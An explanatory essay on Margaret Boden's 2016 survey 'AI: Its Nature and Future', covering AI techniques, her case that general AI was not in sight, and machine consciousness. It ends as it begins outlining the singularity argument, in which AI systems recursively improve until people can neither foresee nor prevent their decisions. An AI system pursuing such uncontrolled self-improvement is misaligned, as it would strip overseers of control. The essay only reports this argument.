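# Margaret Boden's "AI: Its Nature and Future" (2016): its claims, its reviews and how they have aged

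## Boden and her survey of AI techniques in 2016

*AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016) is a short survey of artificial intelligence by the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1936–2025). Oxford University Press published it for general readers. Boden explains how the main techniques work, asks whether a machine could have general intelligence or consciousness, and ends with a sceptical chapter on the singularity, the supposed point at which machines become more intelligent than people and keep improving themselves. She describes the field as it stood in about 2015, when deep learning had begun to win contests and today's conversational systems did not yet exist.

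Boden came to AI from outside computing. According to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025), she studied medical sciences at Cambridge, intending to become a psychiatrist, and then philosophy, which she taught at Birmingham for three years before going to Harvard for psychology. At Harvard she found *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, an early attempt to apply computational ideas across psychology. The philosopher Andy Clark, in the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden*, calls it in some ways the template for her own work. She joined Sussex in 1965, helped to start its Cognitive Studies Programme in the early 1970s, and in about 1987 became the first dean of a school that brought together philosophers, psychologists, linguists and computer scientists. Her *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977) drew a generation of British students into the subject.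 *The Creative Mind* (1990) gave a computational account of human creativity, and *Mind as Machine* (2006) told the history of cognitive science in two volumes. She told an interviewer for *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (2018) that this history "captured my life's work", and because of it she had already decided what mattered before she began the much shorter 2016 book.

The later edition's further reading, which the publisher Hindawi reproduces, refers readers to *Mind as Machine* for a longer treatment of every topic except deep learning and the singularity. Boden did not have that long history to draw on when she wrote about those two topics.

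The first edition has seven chapters and 198 pages, about 170 of them text. Chapter 1 defines AI and sketches its early history. Chapter 2 covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, which Boden calls the field's Holy Grail. Chapter 3 covers language, creativity and emotion, chapter 4 neural networks, and chapter 5 robots and "artificial life", the computer modelling of living things. The last two chapters discuss whether any of this would be real intelligence and whether the singularity will come. Oxford reissued the book in paperback in August 2018 as *Artificial Intelligence: A Very Short Introduction*, with the same seven chapters and a small change to the title of the second. The survey in the paperback therefore dates from 2016.

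### What Boden means by AI

Boden defines AI as the attempt to "make computers do the sorts of things that minds can do". This includes reasoning, which people ordinarily call intelligent, and also seeing, associating and moving a limb, which they mostly don't. She treats intelligence as a space of many different information-processing abilities, so she sees no reason to expect one technique to cover them all or one number to measure them.

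Boden gives AI two aims. The technological aim is to get useful things done by any method that works, even one unlike a mind's. The scientific aim is to use AI's concepts and models to answer questions about people and other living things. Most researchers pursue only the first. Boden cared more about the second, so she includes methods of little commercial importance that help explain how an animal walks or an embryo takes shape.

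The idea of a virtual machine connects the two aims. A virtual machine is the information-processing system that programmers have in mind when writing a program and users have in mind when running it, described apart from the hardware. Someone using a word processor, for example, deals with words and paragraphs, while the chips inside switch voltages. Boden compares this to an orchestra, whose instruments must obey the laws of physics while the audience attends to the music. Descriptions at the two levels can differ sharply. A neural network is a parallel virtual machine, with many units working at once, but engineers have often run one on a sequential computer, which performs one operation after another.

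Boden sees the human mind as a set of interacting virtual machines that the brain implements. Psychologists can then study what the mind computes without waiting for a full account of neurons, and a program can serve as a theory precise enough to run. This view is more a philosophical commitment than a finding. Anyone who thinks that a mind depends on being alive, or on the particular chemistry of brains, will reject it from the start.

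She sorts the virtual machines of AI into five types:

- Symbolic AI, or GOFAI ("Good Old-Fashioned AI"), reasons by applying explicit rules to symbols. Its natural uses are planning and logical argument.
- Neural networks consist of many simple connected units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. They suit pattern recognition.
- Evolutionary programming makes random changes to programs and keeps the better ones.
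- A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes state by a rule that looks only at its neighbours. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead one comes alive if exactly three are. Rules as bare as these produce shapes that travel across the grid.
- Dynamical systems are sets of equations for quantities that change continuously and affect one another, such as the joint angles of a walking robot.

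Boden values the last two chiefly as models of biological development. Most work in AI has used the first three.

### A planner that sets sub-goals

Symbolic planning follows the pattern of the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in the late 1950s. The programmer supplies descriptions of the present state and the goal, and a list of actions with their preconditions (what must be true before an action can happen) and effects. The program then works backwards from the differences between the present state and the goal.

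Newell and Simon illustrated the procedure with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the present state and the goal is distance. Driving is one way to reduce it, but that requires a working car. The car will not start, so "have a working car" becomes a sub-goal. A new battery would meet it. A garage can fit one, but the parent must first tell the garage what is needed, which becomes a further sub-goal. A telephone call achieves that and has no unmet precondition, so the program can stop searching and carry out the steps in reverse order. The parent calls the garage, has the battery fitted and then drives to the school.

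If ten actions are available at each moment and the plan needs eight steps, there are a hundred million possible sequences. Considering only actions that reduce a difference between the current state and the goal cuts these to a handful. This rule is a heuristic, a guide that usually helps but sometimes misleads. Some puzzles require a step away from the goal, such as rowing back across a river with people already ferried over, and a planner that only takes steps toward the goal will get stuck on them.

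Symbolic planning was still in use in 2016. Boden reports a claim by the US Department of Defense that AI planning saved more money on battlefield logistics in the first Iraq war than the department had ever invested in AI. People can also see why each step is in a symbolic plan, which they can't do with a neural network. But someone has to write down every action, precondition and effect beforehand.

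### A network that learns from its errors

In a neural network, nobody writes the rules. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by the weight (strength) of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, and sends out a signal that depends on the total. Training means finding good weights. This is simple in a network with only an input and an output layer, because one can see which connections fed a wrong answer. With a "hidden" layer in between, it is unclear how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. Backpropagation solves this by sending the error backwards through the connections that carried the signals forwards.

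Boden explains the method in words, but a very small network can illustrate it with numbers. Suppose one input unit, set to 1, feeds two hidden units, A and B, which feed a single output unit through weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

1. The signal goes forward. Let A and B each have an activation of 0.5. The output unit simply adds what reaches it: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.
2. The trainer compares this with the right answer, here 1.0. The error is 0.5.
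3. The error goes back in proportion to the weights. A's share is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and B's is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A had four times the influence on the output and takes four times the blame.
4. A correction follows for each unit's activation, because a unit that is already nearly full on or full off barely responds to a change in its input. For the usual S-shaped response the correction is the activation times one minus the activation, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The shares become 0.10 and 0.025.
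5. Every weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight into A rises by 0.01 and the weight into B by 0.0025, while the two output weights rise by 0.025 each.

When run forward again, the network outputs about 0.527 instead of 0.5. The improvement is slight, and training repeats the cycle over many examples. Deep learning applies the same procedure to networks with many hidden layers, each building on the patterns found by the previous layer.

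Boden considers two features of the method important. It needs a teacher, because without the right answer at step 2 there is no error to send back. It is also biologically doubtful. Signals in the brain cross a synapse in one direction, so a neuron has no evident way to send an error back along the path the signal took. A technique can therefore serve the technological aim very well but the scientific one poorly.

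### A robot that evolved its own eye

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate programs, each encoded as a string of symbols that serves as its genome. Every candidate attempts the task and receives a score, and those with better scores are more likely to breed. To breed them, the algorithm splices part of one string to part of another and changes a few symbols at random. The offspring form the next generation, and the process repeats. The programmer decides how to score success but provides neither rules for achieving it nor a teacher.

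Boden knew this work first-hand. Phil Husbands, whom she helped to appoint at Sussex, recalls in the Cognitive Science Society tributes that a few weeks after he started, she came to his office and asked him to explain the difference between two types of evolutionary algorithm. He says she then made him go through his equations again in plain English. Her example in the book comes from his group. She describes a robot whose control system evolved a detector for one edge of a white cardboard triangle and used the detector to steer.

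*Seeing the Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994), the original report, shows how little machinery the experiment needed. The robot was a cylinder 15 centimetres across that hung from a motorised frame, with a camera pointed at a rotating mirror. A triangle and a rectangle of white paper, equal in height and base width, were on one wall. One part of each genome set the size and position of three circular patches in the camera's view, and the robot received only the average brightness of each patch, on a scale from 0 to 15. The other part specified a neural network that turned those values into movement, so the robot's vision and control system evolved together. Candidates gained points for getting close to the triangle and lost points for lingering near the rectangle. Testing each generation of 30 took about an hour and a half.

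After about 15 generations, roughly a day of running, some controllers went to the triangle and ignored the rectangle from all four starting positions. The best controller used only two of its three patches. The robot drove straight ahead only when the second patch was bright and the first was dark. With any other combination it turned, and when both were dark it turned on the spot. The positions of the patches suited the geometry of the triangle, so the combination for driving straight tended to persist as the robot approached. Near the rectangle, both patches soon filled with white and the robot turned away.

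Harvey and colleagues describe the mechanism as a layout of patches and connections. Boden's "edge detector" is a fair description of it, because a boundary between white and black produces a bright patch beside a dark one at a fixed angle. Her short version leaves out how much people helped. Two early runs from random populations, on the easier task of finding a large white target, had made little progress after 15 generations. The team then picked one individual from a random population because its behaviour seemed interesting, and filled the next generation with its clones. The triangle experiment began with descendants of that individual, which had already evolved to find first a wide target and then a narrow one.

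Other results from the same apparatus show the method's characteristic risk. Some controllers scored well by using stray features of the room, and when the team moved the target, these controllers chased spots of reflected light on the walls. In another case, a software fault had disabled the touch sensors and left one input unit producing random noise, and the successful network had come to depend on that noise.

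The Sussex machine also belongs to "situated" robotics, which was modeled on insects. Earlier robots built an internal map, used it to plan, and then moved. From the mid-1980s, Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots without maps or plans. Layers of reflexes linked their sensors directly to their motors, much as in a cockroach crossing rough ground. Brooks reasoned that a robot can sense the world directly instead of relying on a description of it. Boden had seen a precursor of these machines as a teenager at the 1951 Festival of Britain, where the neurophysiologist Grey Walter showed mechanical "tortoises" that used a few electronic parts to steer by a light.

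### The split in the field and the case for hybrids

Planners and neural networks both trace back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that idealised neurons, each either on or off, could carry out the operations of logic. This could be read to mean that thinking is logic or that thinking is what networks do, and for some years researchers felt no need to choose. In Boden's account, by about 1960 they had divided into two camps with little respect for each other. Those interested mainly in life stayed with cybernetics, the study of self-regulation and feedback in animals and machines, while those interested in mind turned to symbolic programs. People working on networks cared about both, but they studied learning by association rather than reasoning about particular contents, which left them on the cybernetic side.

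The symbolic approach soon had the advantage. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a network of the late 1950s that learned to classify patterns, had attracted large promises. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could not compute some very simple functions. The standard example is "exactly one of these two inputs is on". A unit fires when its weighted total exceeds a threshold. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so the threshold cannot be below zero. It must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the weights also exceeds the threshold, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. Adding a hidden layer solves the problem, but in 1969 there was no well-known way to train one. Minsky and Papert doubted that the extension would be fruitful, and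 most of the money and students went elsewhere.

Neural networks returned to prominence in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden layers. In the same year, Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes arguing that a concept is a pattern of activity across a whole network rather than something located in one part of it. One of their networks learned the past tenses of English verbs from examples, without being given the rule. As it learned, it went through a phase of adding "-ed" to irregular verbs, as children do.

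Researchers in symbolic AI and neural networks each claimed to explain the mind, and Boden thinks each group was right about part of it. Networks cope with noise and missing information, and can recognise a face from a glimpse. The networks she surveyed were poor at following a strict order of steps or a hierarchy of goals, which symbolic programs do best. To illustrate how people do both, she uses a theory of action that the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice developed in the 1980s. In this theory, habitual actions compete for control, much as units in a network do, and the one that the surroundings stimulate most strongly tends to win. A slower, deliberate system intervenes when there is a plan to follow. The theory accounts for lapses such as going upstairs to fetch a book, noticing an unmade bed, making it and coming down without the book.

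Boden concluded that if minds use sequential and parallel processing together, human-level AI would need hybrid systems that combine symbolic processing with neural networks, and probably methods that nobody had yet invented. She did not expect deep learning alone to achieve it.

Boden's conclusion about machines is less secure than the psychology behind it. Her hybrid is a claim about virtual machines, and she says a virtual machine can be sequential even when the system underneath is parallel. In the brain, for example, many neurons work at once, yet a person can do long division one line at a time. Even if a human-level system must reason step by step as well as recognise patterns, it remains open whether engineers have to build the step-by-step part separately or whether a large enough network could learn it.

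## Why the book held that human-level AI was not in sight

Boden makes her case about human-level AI in chapters 2 to 4, mixed in with the survey of techniques, and never sets it out in steps. It has four premises:

1. Faster computers will not produce general intelligence unless someone also designs better virtual machines for them to run.
2. General intelligence needs common sense and a sense of relevance, meaning a grasp of what matters in the situation at hand.
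3. Language, creativity and emotion belong to human intelligence, and a machine can't match people at any of them without common sense and relevance.
4. No method known in 2015 supplied these.

Boden concludes that AGI "isn't within sight". She is judging the prospects as of 2015, and her conclusion allows for a method that nobody had yet thought of. The argument therefore depends most on premise 4, which she supports with a series of systems that did something impressive and then failed at something people find easy.

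### More computing power

The steady growth of computing power, which optimists about AGI liked to cite, does little for a planner that tries every sequence of actions. If the planner has ten possible actions at each moment, a computer a thousand times faster lets it look only three steps further ahead in the same time. A good heuristic helps far more. If it cuts the ten actions to two at each moment, the effort that once covered every eight-step plan covers every 26-step plan. That improvement comes from the virtual machine and needs no new hardware.

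The point is weaker for neural networks. Backpropagation was decades old when faster computers and larger datasets made deep learning successful, and the basic method had changed little. Computing power had greatly improved an existing virtual machine, and Boden's first premise leaves open how far such improvement could go.

### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969, when they were trying to describe actions in logic. A logical rule can specify what an action changes, but a program can't infer from the rule that everything else stays the same, so someone has to add that. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts about the world, this may take nearly 100,000 statements, one for each pairing of an action with a fact it doesn't change. Boden uses the term more broadly, for the difficulty of making a machine take account of what people assume without saying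 it.

Her example is blackberry-picking, and the details are easy to supply. Two friends picking blackberries rely on many unstated assumptions. They assume that the berries already in the bowl will stay there while they pick more, that old clothes are better than new ones because thorns scratch and juice stains, and that they both want ripe berries to eat. A planning program has none of these assumptions unless a programmer has written them down.

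A longer list would not solve the problem, because circumstances change which items on it matter. If the bowl has a hole, the assumption that berries will stay in it is wrong. If it starts to rain, the slippery bank becomes important, but the washing on a neighbour's line does not, unless it belongs to one of the friends. People immediately notice the few facts relevant to what they are doing. A program that checked every fact for relevance would never start picking berries.

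Boden notes that the frame problem disappears where programmers know all the consequences of every action. In chess, for example, the rules determine exactly what each move changes. A program can therefore excel at chess, or at scheduling deliveries within a fixed set of rules, without any progress on the frame problem. Boden sees this as a main reason why success at particular tasks didn't amount to general intelligence.

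### Games, facts and quiz questions

The most general learner in her survey was DQN, the "deep Q-network" built by Google's London company DeepMind. DQN used the same design and settings for 49 Atari video games, though it learned each game separately, and it received only the pixels, the score and the list of possible actions (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015, *From Pixels to Actions*). For any screen, a deep network estimated how many points each action would eventually bring, and the program usually took the action with the highest estimate. After the move, the program added the points it had just gained to the highest estimate for the new screen, which it reduced slightly because those points lay in the future. Backpropagation then reduced the error, which was the difference between this sum and the original estimate.

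DQN also stored its past moves and trained on samples of them. Kumaran and Hassabis compare this "experience replay" to the way the brain's hippocampus reactivates recent experiences during rest. They report that switching the replay off caused "a severe deterioration in performance", a phrase Boden quotes.

She also writes that DQN did better than 75% of humans on 29 of the 49 games, which misreads the result. The 75% is a score relative to a professional games tester, not the share of human players DQN would beat. DeepMind counted random play as 0% and the tester's score as 100%, so if random play earns 100 points and the tester earns 1,100, a program that earns 850 is at 75%. DQN passed that mark in more than half the games.

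Boden's main reservation concerns games that need longer plans. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind. The player scores points throughout that game, so the program could improve bit by bit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a room and avoid a rolling skull before scoring any points. Random attempts almost never get that far, so the program rarely gets any points to learn from.

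Two other projects tried to give machines common sense directly. CYC, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, relied on knowledge entered by people, and Boden reports that it had 62,000 hand-coded relationships for linking its concepts. NELL, the "Never-Ending Language Learner" at Carnegie Mellon University, collected its knowledge by reading the web continuously from 2010. After about five years it held 90 million candidate beliefs, each with a level of confidence, but it still lacked the fact that a string can pull but not push. Such gaps are typical because few people have a reason to write on a web page what others already know from handling everyday things.

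IBM's WATSON beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. One clue was about the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, a gymnast who won gold at the 1904 Olympics. WATSON answered "leg", leaving out that the leg was missing, although its data included this fact. Boden says the programmers then flagged the word "missing" as important, but she expects other mistakes of the same sort.

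Boden describes another clue, whose answer was two disciples of Jesus with names that are both among the ten most popular for babies and end in the same letter. WATSON immediately produced Matthew and Andrew. The human champion reached the same answer, but only after considering James and Judas and rejecting them because he doubted that Judas was a popular name. Boden thinks WATSON could not have made this judgement of relevance. The example is weaker than the one about the missing leg, because a table of baby names would also rule out Judas. It does show that the machine and the man found the answer in different ways, which matters more for her scientific aim than for the technological one.

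Her diagnosis fits some of these failures better than others. NELL and WATSON made mistakes about things that people take for granted, but DQN's trouble with Montezuma's Revenge had at least as much to do with how rarely the game gives points.

### Language without grammar

Early researchers on language tried to give programs a grammar. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from the early 1970s, worked out the structure of quite complicated English sentences and obeyed instructions about toy blocks in a simulated world. By 2015 statistics had largely replaced this approach. A translation program could learn from documents in two languages, such as the English and French records of the Canadian parliament, by counting which words and phrases tended to correspond. The French word "chambre" can mean a bedroom or a house of parliament, but it is overwhelmingly translated as "House" when it appears beside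 "des communes". The program can use these counts to choose the right word without a grammar or any idea of what a parliament is.

For many practical purposes, this statistical approach worked better than grammar had. But psychologists learned little from it about how people understand a sentence, and it did not solve the problem of relevance. A program can use counts to choose between two meanings of a word when similar phrases have occurred before, but counts help less when the right reading depends on who is speaking and why.

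Boden thought it harder for a machine to generate text than to accept it. A program that accepts text can skip what it can't analyse. A search engine, for example, can handle a few ungrammatical words because the user will sort through the results. A program that writes has to choose what is worth saying, leave out what the reader already knows and put the rest into grammatical sentences. Her example of success is a program by Anthony Davey that described games of noughts and crosses, using clauses that suited the tactical role of each move. This was possible because the game has so few possibilities that Davey could specify them all. To write a story about people, a program would need a similar grasp of their motives.

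Boden mentions in passing two neural-network techniques that are relevant here. The first is the word vector, a list of numbers that reflects which other words tend to appear near a given word. Suppose that in some collection of texts "coffee" appears 40 times near "drink" and once near "page", "tea" appears 35 times near "drink" and twice near "page", and "novel" appears once near "drink" and 50 times near "page". The lists for "coffee" (40, 1) and "tea" (35, 2) point in almost the same direction, while the list for "novel" (1, 50) points in a very different one, so a program can treat coffee and tea as similar without a definition of either. Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, which a network adjusts during training.

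Boden judged that word vectors were not yet as usable in reasoning or conversation as classical frames. A frame, as Marvin Minsky used the term in the 1970s, is a structure with labelled slots and default values. It shares only its name with the frame problem. A frame for a child's birthday party might have slots for the host, the guests, the cake and the presents, and a default that each guest brings a present. A program can use this frame to infer that Jack, who has an invitation, will need a present. Word vectors put "party" and "present" close together, but closeness alone doesn't determine who brings what to whom.

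She also notes that some networks can predict the next word in a sequence, but she doesn't use this ability in her argument about general intelligence. That was reasonable in 2015, when next-word prediction looked like an aid to typing or speech recognition. However, she gives no reason why word vectors or next-word prediction would not improve further, and her "yet" about word vectors concedes that they might.

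### Three types of creativity

Boden defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable, and divides it into three types:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. A poetic image does this, and so does the comparison of an atom to a solar system.
- Exploratory creativity works within an established style and finds what its rules allow. A composer who writes another fugue in the manner of Bach is exploring.
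- Transformational creativity changes a style's rules, so that ideas become possible that were not possible before. In *The Creative Mind* her favourite case is the chemist August Kekulé, who was used to thinking of carbon molecules as open chains and proposed that benzene was a ring.

Boden found the first type rare in AI, although a computer can easily join ideas at random, because the combinations also have to be relevant. Ten thousand concepts make about 50 million pairs, nearly all of them pointless. People recognise the few apt ones by drawing on a large store of associations from their lives and culture. JAPE, a program that Kim Binsted wrote in the 1990s, avoided the difficulty by sticking to a few templates for punning riddles. In one of its better riddles, a depressed train is called "a low-comotive". The templates guaranteed that the output had the form of a joke, but not that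 people would find it funny.

Exploratory creativity suited AI much better, if someone could first state the rules of a style. Harold Cohen spent decades doing this for AARON, a program that made drawings and later coloured them, and David Cope's program Emmy composed in the styles of several classical composers. Much of the achievement was Cohen's and Cope's own analysis, because they had to work out what made a picture or a piece of music belong to a style before a program could explore it.

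Programmers mostly used evolutionary methods for transformation, because random changes can alter the rules that generate an image or a design. The difficulty is choosing which results to keep. Either the programmer writes the selection criteria in advance, as the Sussex group did when it gave its robot points for approaching a triangle, or a person picks the favourites in each generation. In both cases a new style survives only if it meets a standard from outside the program. Boden therefore saw human-written criteria as a limit on how far these systems could transform anything.

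Human artists also inherit their standards, and audiences used to an old style often reject a new one at first. But artists can come to value something they had disliked and persuade others to value it too. The evolutionary systems of 2015 could not revise their own tests in a comparable way.

### The anxious nursemaid

Most AI work on emotion aimed to recognise people's feelings or imitate how they express them. Boden thought this work overlooked what emotions are for. Her counterexample is MINDER, a program from the philosopher Aaron Sloman's group at Birmingham, which simulates a nursemaid in charge of several babies. Sloman first described the scenario in 1986, according to *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991).

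The nursemaid has to feed the babies, keep them from falling into ditches and take any that fall to a first-aid station. She can also patrol the ditches or build a fence. The babies move unpredictably, so new goals keep arising while she is busy with old ones. In Sloman's design, each goal has a level of insistence, a quick estimate of how urgent and important it is, and a filter keeps less insistent goals from taking up her attention.

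Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter blocks any goal with an insistence below 5. The nursemaid is feeding one baby when another becomes hungry. This creates a goal with an insistence of 3, which the filter blocks, so she goes on feeding. Then a third baby crawls toward a ditch, creating a goal with an insistence of 8. This one passes the filter, and she puts the first baby down and goes to the ditch. Meanwhile, the insistence of the goal to feed the hungry baby rises from 3 to 4 to 6, until it also passes the filter. She can cope with a few babies, but as their number grows, urgent goals interrupt one another so often that she finishes very little.

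Boden describes this condition as a kind of anxiety and considers it useful because it makes the nursemaid deal with the most urgent danger first. She infers that emotions are partly mechanisms for ranking competing goals, and that an AGI would need them. She leaves the separate question of whether the nursemaid feels anything for her chapter on real intelligence.

The program supports only part of this. Wright and Sloman (1997) report in *MINDER1* that the emotion-like state they call "perturbance" can emerge from interactions among the parts of the design. MINDER ranks goals using its estimates of insistence and its filter, not a separate anxiety component, and perturbance appears when these have too much to handle. Sloman accordingly regarded such emotions as by-products of mechanisms that an intelligent agent needs, rather than as needed for their own sake. MINDER gives good grounds for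 thinking that an agent with many goals and limited attention must rank and interrupt them, but it doesn't establish that an agent with more capacity, or fewer babies to look after, would have to be anxious.

The simulation's programmers also did the hardest part themselves, by deciding beforehand that a ditch matters more than a missed meal. A real nursemaid has to notice dangers nobody has listed, such as a loose button or a baby who has gone quiet, and this requires the sense of relevance that Boden found missing elsewhere.

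### "Deep learning isn't the answer"

Boden wrote that deep learning, the obvious candidate for a general method in 2015, "isn't the answer". She admired what it had done for recognising images and speech, but general intelligence, she argued, also requires abilities that networks handled badly. She therefore expected general intelligence to need hybrid systems.

One of these abilities is precision. Adding up weighted evidence suits judgements that allow degrees, but answers in arithmetic and logic are either right or wrong. A network that has learned addition from examples may rate 4 as by far the most likely sum of 2 and 2, but it has no rule that makes 4 the only possible sum, and it may go wrong on numbers unlike those in its training. A symbolic program applies the rules of addition and is right every time. The difference grows with the length of the task. If each step is right 99% of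 the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is free of mistakes only about 37% of the time.

This is a serious objection to relying on the networks of 2015 for exact reasoning. It is weaker against networks in general, because a network that learned to write down and check its steps, as people do with long sums, would not need a perfect internal rule.

### What kind of claim each one is

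Much of the evidence in these chapters concerns what particular systems could not do in 2015. DQN did badly at games that required long-term planning, NELL had not learned how string behaves, and WATSON overlooked the fact that a leg was missing. Later progress does not make these reports wrong, because the reports describe only the systems of the time. But the failures support a forecast only if they came from the method itself and would have persisted with a larger network or more data.

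The claim that no known method could deliver AGI goes further, because it is about how far existing techniques could be developed. Boden's verdict on deep learning and her conclusion that AGI "isn't within sight" are claims of the same kind. She has reasons of principle for some of this. Hand-coded knowledge will always omit something, and an evolutionary program is limited by the test that people have fixed for it. Her case against learning from very large amounts of text is much thinner, resting largely on NELL, which extracted separate facts from the web, and on her brief comments about word vectors.

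Boden also suggests that relevance may be beyond any machine, because what matters to people comes from living a human life, which involves having a body, needing food and company, and caring for children. Failed programs could not prove this, and a successful one might not disprove it, since a defender could reply that the program had only taken its sense of relevance from people. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with her own theory of mind. If the mind is a set of virtual machines in the brain, some of them must pick out what is relevant when a person goes blackberry-picking, and the frame problem is then a puzzle for psychology as much as for engineering. People may acquire those virtual machines by living a human life, but that doesn't mean nothing else could acquire them in another way.

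## Real intelligence, the singularity and the reviews of 2016 to 2018

In chapter 6 Boden sets aside her doubts about whether anyone will build an AGI and supposes that one exists and does everything as well as a person does. She asks whether it would really be intelligent or only behave that way, and answers that nobody knows, because philosophers have no agreed account of consciousness, meaning or life. She does think that programs can model what consciousness does in a mind, and that the lack of brain cells doesn't prove a computer can't think. But she leaves open whether a computer could feel anything, whether its symbols could mean anything, and whether only living things can have minds.

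### The Turing test

In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer would play so well that an average judge, after five minutes, would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly.

Boden treats the Turing test as a side issue in a paper that Turing meant mainly as a research programme. She cites his friend Robin Gandy, who regarded the paper as propaganda and remembered Turing giggling as he read parts of it aloud. Philosophers usually object that the test measures only behaviour. A philosophical "zombie", which acts exactly like a person but feels nothing, would pass it. This objection works only if zombies are possible, which depends on what consciousness is.

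### What consciousness does and how it feels

People use the word "conscious" to draw many distinctions, such as between attending to something and ignoring it, or between acting deliberately and acting without thinking. Boden calls these distinctions functional, because they concern how a mind processes information. In Oxford University Press' *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, a short interview about the book's themes, she says AI researchers have already modelled all of them up to a point.

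Her main example is LIDA, from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis. It is based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes work unconsciously and in parallel, competing for access to a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winner's message to all the other processes, and that message is what the person is conscious of at that moment.

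Imagine someone driving along a familiar road while talking to a passenger. Some mental processes handle the steering and others follow the conversation. When a ball rolls into the road, the process that detects it wins the competition for the workspace, which broadcasts its message to the other processes. The driver then remembers that children run after balls, brakes and stops talking mid-sentence. Because the message is broadcast, it doesn't have to be decided beforehand which processes will need it. LIDA runs through a similar cycle several times a second, taking in information, broadcasting the most important item and choosing an action.

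Boden says that LIDA is largely a plan in words and that the group has programmed only part of it. She adds that Baars took ideas from early AI programs with "blackboard architectures", in which separate modules wrote partial results to a shared store for others to use. An idea had gone from AI to psychology and back, which is the kind of exchange she wanted from AI's scientific aim.

None of this explains phenomenal consciousness, such as the taste of sugar or the terror of seeing a tiger. LIDA could broadcast information about the ball without any experience of seeing it. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "the hard problem" for the question of why information processing feels like anything. Boden discusses three responses that draw on computing or brain science and have different implications for machines.

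Paul Churchland identifies experiences with brain states. If the tongue has four kinds of receptor, every taste corresponds to a point in a four-dimensional space, and tasting a peach is just the brain being at one of those points. On this view, an ordinary computer would have no tastes, though a complete emulation of a brain might. Daniel Dennett argues that once a theory covers everything a person can notice, distinguish and do, there is nothing left to explain. In his view, zombies are impossible, and a machine with all those abilities would be conscious.

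Aaron Sloman, whose group wrote the nursemaid program, thinks that experiences are real but belong to the mind's virtual machine. They are private because only other parts of the same virtual machine have access to them, and hard to describe because the parts that produce speech have incomplete access. On this view, a complex enough computer could have such states. Sloman's account fits Boden's own theory of mind best. It explains why people would report private experiences they can't put into words, but Chalmers could still ask why the states feel like anything. Boden doesn't claim to have an answer, and says people who don't understand phenomenal consciousness are in no position to assert or deny that computers could have it.

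### Whether a computer's symbols mean anything

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that a physical system for manipulating symbols has all that general intelligence requires. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle replied with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the shapes against the rules and passes back other shapes. The people outside read these as sensible answers, though he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. Searle added that understanding depends on the brain's biochemistry, much as photosynthesis depends on a plant's biochemistry.

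Boden rejects the addition. She says nobody knows how brain tissue gives rise to meaning, so nobody is entitled to say that silicon couldn't. She had also answered the main argument in a 1988 essay. She argued there that a program's symbols are more than shapes because they make a computer do things, and that the man in the room must at least understand the language of his rulebook. Her reply shows that a running program has some of the causal powers that meaning seems to need, but not that it understands Chinese.

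Boden finds no better agreement about where meaning comes from, and she leaves the question open. On a causal theory, "cow" means cow because cows cause people to think of the word. But a person who mistakes a horse for a cow in the fog still means cow, although a horse caused the thought. Ruth Millikan's evolutionary theory can handle such mistakes, because it ties the meaning of a mental state to what natural selection favoured it for. On this theory, an AGI that engineers designed from scratch would mean nothing by its words, and the Sussex robot that evolved its own way of finding a triangle might have a better claim to meaning than WATSON.

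### Whether a mind has to be alive

Biologists usually list self-organisation, growth, reproduction, evolution, responsiveness and metabolism among the features of life. Boden thinks that programs could in principle have all of these except metabolism, because the others are ways of organising information. In metabolism, an organism uses energy and chemicals to build and maintain its own body. A simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything, and a robot that recharges its battery uses energy but doesn't build new parts of itself with it.

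Boden concludes that if life requires metabolism, no computer is alive, and if mind also requires life, no computer has a mind. She accepts that metabolism is essential to life but regards the link from life to mind as unproven. All known minds belong to living things, which suggests a link, but nobody has shown why a mind must be alive. Her own theory gives some reason to doubt that it must, because it describes the mind apart from its hardware.

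### The case for the singularity

Chapter 7 turns from whether machine intelligence would be real to whether it will arrive and then run out of control. The case for the singularity, as Boden reports it, goes roughly like this:

1. AI reaches human level.
2. A human-level system can do AI research, so it designs a more intelligent successor.
3. The successor designs a better one in turn, and the systems copy themselves, until they far surpass people both in ability and in number.
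4. Computers then make the most important decisions, and people can neither foresee the results nor prevent them.

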